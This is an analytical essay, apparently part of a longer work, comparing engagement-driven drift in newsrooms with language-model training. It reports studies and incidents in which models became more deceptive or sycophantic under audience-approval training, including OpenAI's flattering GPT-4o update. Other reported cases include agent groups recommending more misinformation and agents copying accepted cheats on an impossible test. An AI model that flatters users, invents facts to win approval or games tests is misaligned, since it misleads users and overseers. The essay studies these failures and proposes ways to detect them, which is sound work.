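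Chartbeat added AI suggestions to its headline-testing tool in 2024. Chartbeat's *What AI Headline Testing reveals about audience engagement* covers the first half of 2025, when tests without AI still outnumbered tests with it by ten to one. In the tests with AI, the suggested headlines won 27 percent of the time and the original headlines won 26 percent. But tests with AI raised the click-through rate by 32 percent on average, compared with 6 percent for tests without it.

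That gap is weak evidence that models write better headlines. Editors chose which stories to use AI for and reported its use themselves. Chartbeat also sells the tool. AI suggestions may have increased the number of headlines in a test, and a larger pool tends to produce a more clickable winner, whoever writes the headlines.

Models can also predict which headline will get more clicks. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, used pairs of Upworthy headlines with clearly different click rates. When they asked a small model which headline it would click on, it picked the winner 53.7 percent of the time. After they trained the same model on clicks from Upworthy's earlier tests, it picked the winner in 86.5 percent of the later pairs. Claude Opus 5.5, a much more capable model from Anthropic, was right 72.1 percent of the time without such training. Choosing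 the best of all the headlines for a story, about four in total, was harder, and the trained model was right 46 percent of the time.

A site with such a predictor could have a model write 100 headlines and publish only the one with the highest score. But the predictor learned from headlines that Upworthy's staff wrote, and it could be badly wrong about the unusual headlines that score highest in a much longer list. This is the extremal failure described earlier, and the site would have no clicks on the other 99 headlines to reveal it, because readers would never see them.

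Developers can add a second goal alongside engagement. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) describes a system in which one scoring model steers headlines toward engagement and another steers them away from clickbait. *Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (2025) reports that a model trained to increase engagement and limit polarization made news articles more engaging without making them significantly more polarizing. Training on audience response can therefore avoid a particular harm if developers anticipate that harm, measure it, and train the model to avoid it.

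### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models only to win over an audience, then checked what else had changed. They had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They told the models to seek as many likes as possible for the posts "while staying faithful to the facts," and set similar limits for the other texts. The models thus had a stated goal besides audience approval, as P1 requires.

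For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two texts. GPT-4o mini, a model from OpenAI, played 20 people with different biographies, who commented on both texts and chose one. El and Zou then used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, they discarded the losing text and trained the model to reproduce the winner, along with the reasoning the model had written before it. In text feedback, they also trained the model to predict the 20 comments:

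loss = loss on the winning text + λ × loss on the comments.

A loss measures how badly a model predicts a text, and training reduces it. El and Zou set λ, the weight on the loss for the comments, to 1. A comment can show which part of a pitch worked, whereas a vote shows only which pitch won.

They tested the trained models against the untrained ones on 1,024 new cases for each kind of writing, and used GPT-4o to look for harmful content. The figures below are percentages. Win rates are against the untrained model, and the other rows give the share of texts with each problem.

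| Measure | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, untrained | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: win rate | 50.0 | 50.1 | 50.5 | 50.0 | 56.3 | 55.9 |
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Elections: win rate | 50.0 | 52.4 | 53.0 | 50.0 | 54.2 | 54.9 |
| Elections: populist language | 26.7 | 30.0 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 24.5 | 25.0 |
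| Elections: disinformation | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Social media: win rate | 50.0 | 55.4 | 57.5 | 50.0 | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The problem became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and problem. If rises and falls were equally likely and independent, nine or more rises would occur about 1 percent of the time. After text feedback, one pitch described a watch case as silicone, though the product description did not mention the material. A post about a bombing in Pakistan gave the death toll as 80, when the article had said at least 78.

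The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look steeper than it was. It sets a 6.3 percent increase in sales beside a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training methods, and its election figures combine results from different models. Percentage increases also make small numbers look dramatic. The largest, a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation in Qwen's posts, was an increase from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49, which is too large to be chance. But Qwen's 57 percent rise in misrepresentation after rejection fine-tuning was an increase from about 9 pitches to 15, which could easily be chance, and its sales barely rose. Llama's posts won more likes and contained less disinformation after training.

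"Disinformation" also had a narrow meaning. GPT-4o checked for numbers that were not in the source, so it would have missed a false claim without a number and flagged a correct figure that the model drew from elsewhere.

### What a simulated audience can and cannot show

El and Zou asked 38 people to choose between pitches from the untrained Llama and from the version trained with text feedback. The participants preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 percent, almost exactly the same share as the simulated shoppers. This is good evidence that the gain in appeal was not limited to the simulation, although the choices covered only 49 products. The participants were not spending their own money, and none of them received a product that turned out to differ from its pitch. Real customers can return a product or warn others, so the test does not show whether deception would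 keep increasing sales.

The harms depended on the audience. Some of the biographies came from films, including that of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When El and Zou described each person only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, the models still became more persuasive. Misrepresentation and populist language again increased, by an average of 18 and 19 percent respectively. But disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. A developer who tested a model on only one simulated audience could therefore miss or overstate a problem.

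The study also involves less competition than its subtitle, "When LLMs Compete for Audiences," suggests. Each model learned from choices between two of its own drafts, much as Upworthy's writers learned from tests of their own headlines. Neither model responded to a rival that was also improving. The results support the claim that selection by an audience can worsen what a writer produces (P3), but they do not measure how much competition would add to that effect.

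### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI ran a similar loop on real people. An update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. Under OpenAI's existing Model Spec, the assistant was there to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time," Fortune reported. This written rule matters because, as Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, people can call almost any bad outcome unintended if nobody specified the intention beforehand.

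OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks went wrong. During training, OpenAI rates a model's answers with several reward signals and makes highly rated answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down often marks a real mistake, but users also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. The company believes this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited flattery. If so, the result was emergent in the sense used here. But OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not report an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal.

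Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good and users in an A/B test liked the new version, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, the technical term for this kind of flattery, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the favorable test results. It decided to release the new version based on those results.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, citing four employees, that users in the A/B test were also more likely to come back to the flattering version each day. Return visits would have been a better check than clicks at Upworthy, because readers misled by a headline may stay away. Here they favored the flattering model, because flattery gives users a reason to return.

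OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, decided by Sunday that something was wrong, and began to withdraw it on Monday. Upworthy, by contrast, took 16 months after its peak to change course publicly. When someone asked ChatGPT about opening a café that served soggy cereal, it replied that the idea had potential. Flattery this blatant drew complaints from users, which helped OpenAI respond quickly.

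The correction was only partial. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back to a version from late March that was also too flattering, rather than an older one, because the older one would have been worse at mathematics, science and coding. In August, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, a less validating model. The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The April update was in use for only a few days, so it cannot explain most of these crises. Nobody knows how many of them would have happened anyway.

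OpenAI also had earlier warnings. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research there, said that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." In a study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study shows that use is a poor measure of benefit, though it does not show that heavy use caused harm, since distress may have led people to use ChatGPT more. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. As at Facebook, the problem may have emerged without anyone intending it, but by then the company knew the risk of pursuing the metric.

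### Organizations made of agents

People at OpenAI still decided what to release. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied organizations made up entirely of agents, meaning language models with assigned roles. They gave the same tasks to single agents and to groups running the same model, so differences in the results came mainly from how the work was organized.

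One of the 12 tasks resembles choosing stories for a front page. The agents had to write software that recommended 50 articles and attracted as many views as possible. Some of the articles were misinformation, and the researchers assigned these more views on average so that popularity would conflict with accuracy. With Claude Opus 4.1, software written by groups of agents attracted more views than software written by single agents, but it recommended more misinformation. Its ethics score, based on the share of misinformation, was 0.14 lower on a scale from 0 to 1.

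The groups seem to have stopped considering accuracy when they divided up the work. Single agents combined a model's predictions with explicit safeguards, such as a filter for sensational keywords, in 30 of 50 runs, while the groups used predictions alone in 37 of 50. In one run, an agent proposed a strategy that maximized misinformation, and a colleague approved it despite having written a more balanced one. This resembles the earlier example of ten editors whose separate choices produce a front page none of them would endorse.

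The other tasks included ten for an imaginary consulting firm, such as raising a bank's profits. Some agents did object to these on ethical grounds, and the other agents stopped emailing them. An agent working alone was more likely than a group to refuse a task, but refusals explained only about 22 percent of the difference in ethics scores. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin also judged the groups' work less ethical, giving it an average score of 0.38, compared with 0.72 for the work of single agents.

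The gap between groups and single agents depended on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, it shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consulting tasks. In the news task, both groups and single agents recommended less misinformation with Opus 4.5, but the gap between them stayed the same. Two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap. Dividing work among agents can therefore make an organization less aligned than its members, but does not always.

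### Imitation between agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, isolated the effect of seeing a colleague's bad work succeed, which newsroom studies could not do. Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The agents were told not to write code just to satisfy the test and to report any task they could not complete. When working alone, 7 percent of agents using an OpenAI model cheated. In teams, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those who had seen only honest work.

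Vaid then kept the example of cheating the same but added a line saying that an audit had reversed its acceptance, which cut copying from 96 to 68 percent. Most agents still copied, probably because the example also showed them how to pass an otherwise impossible test. Telling agents working alone that passing code would be accepted led 30 of 68 to cheat, although they had seen no example. That statement had much the same role as Gawker's traffic targets, since in both cases workers learned what the organization rewarded without being told to break a rule.

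Warnings worked better before a cheat was accepted. When an honest agent warned the team about a cheat that had no label, 20 percent of agents cheated, compared with 82 percent after the same warning about an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater and no labels, cheating rose from 11 to 30 percent in three rounds, but only to 12 percent when honest agents posted warnings.

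These agents could never pass by working honestly, whereas a newsroom writer can usually find some honest way to attract readers. The habit also did not always last. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so imitation is not inevitable even when an agent can see that cheating succeeds.

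### What carries over from newsrooms

Selection by audience response is the part of the newsroom case that applies most directly to language models. Upworthy's editors kept the headlines that won clicks, El and Zou kept the texts that won votes, and OpenAI trained its model toward answers that won approval. The evidence is better for models because researchers can compare versions with and without this training on the same task.

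Imitation can also spread a style among language models, but a company that runs one model for everyone hardly needs it. Upworthy's style spread as writers at other sites learned to copy it, whereas OpenAI's update took two days to change the answers that hundreds of millions of people received. The evidence that competition played a role is only circumstantial. OpenAI's growth target came with a warning that the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen, a position similar to that of publishers that depended on Facebook.

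Journalists' professional norms do not carry over to language models in the same form. A journalist can refuse an assignment, worry about a reputation among colleagues or quit, whereas a model's restraint depends on how its developers trained it and varies widely. Qwen invented more figures after training despite an instruction to stay faithful to the facts, while Claude Opus 5.5 kept to its rules even when its teammates cheated. Journalists' own norms also protect only partially against these problems once they use a model. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2026) found that only five of 100 newspaper articles flagged as AI-written disclosed the use of AI, and that AI-generated articles were 8.2 times as likely as human-written ones to contain invented claims.

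Models also change much faster than writers do. Each training run in El and Zou's study took one or two hours on a single processor, while Gawker's writers spent years learning what drew traffic. A model can therefore drift between monthly reviews, but researchers can also reproduce the drift quickly to find its cause.

Finally, a developer can restore an earlier model, as OpenAI did when it replaced the April model in about a day. Gawker could not make its writers forget which stories had worked, even if it ended their traffic bonuses. But the version OpenAI restored also flattered users, which shows that a rollback helps only if the company has kept a sound earlier version and is willing to lose later improvements. A rollback also doesn't undo a model's effects on its users. When GPT-5 arrived, some users complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend.

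### Detection measures with direct counterparts

Several of the measures that would have revealed drift in a newsroom work for models with little change.

| Newsroom measure | Counterpart for a model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Second outcome in a headline test | Check each winning text for claims that its source does not support | Finds only the problems it looks for |
| Holdout | Keep a random group of users on the older model | The older model may already have the fault |
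| Blind ratings | Have people judge answers without knowing which version wrote them | Slow compared with training |
| Reader survey | Ask users days later whether the advice helped | Flattered users may still be satisfied |
| Tracking of language | Count praise, agreement and invented figures in each version's answers | New wording can escape the count |

The second outcome is the easiest to add. A developer needs only about 500 posts from each version of its model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in invented figures as large as the one in Qwen's posts, from 1.7 to 4.8 percent, and another model can check the posts. Newsrooms can make a similar comparison with readers. Chartbeat already counts "engaged clicks," which exclude people who leave at once. In *AI in the Newsroom*, Brottrager and colleagues (2025) registered a trial that randomly assigns a regional newspaper's readers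 to articles by journalists, models or both together, and measures whether readers click and what they do afterward.

A holdout would have helped OpenAI less than a direct test for flattery, because the users in its A/B test preferred the faulty version. OpenAI said in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should catch advice users come to regret, but not flattery they continue to enjoy. Blind ratings against the Model Spec do not have this weakness, since the raters are not the people being flattered.

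Regression across past tests is harder to apply to language models. By May 2025 OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o, too few to show whether user approval predicts lasting benefit. The many smaller changes that OpenAI tests separately could supply more data.

A developer can give the same task to one agent and to the whole group, as Shen and colleagues did, and measure what the division of labor changes. This is the most useful comparison for organizations made of agents, and it has no newsroom equivalent. Vaid also recommends marking code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, which follows the same principle as keeping blind headline ratings out of writers' targets.
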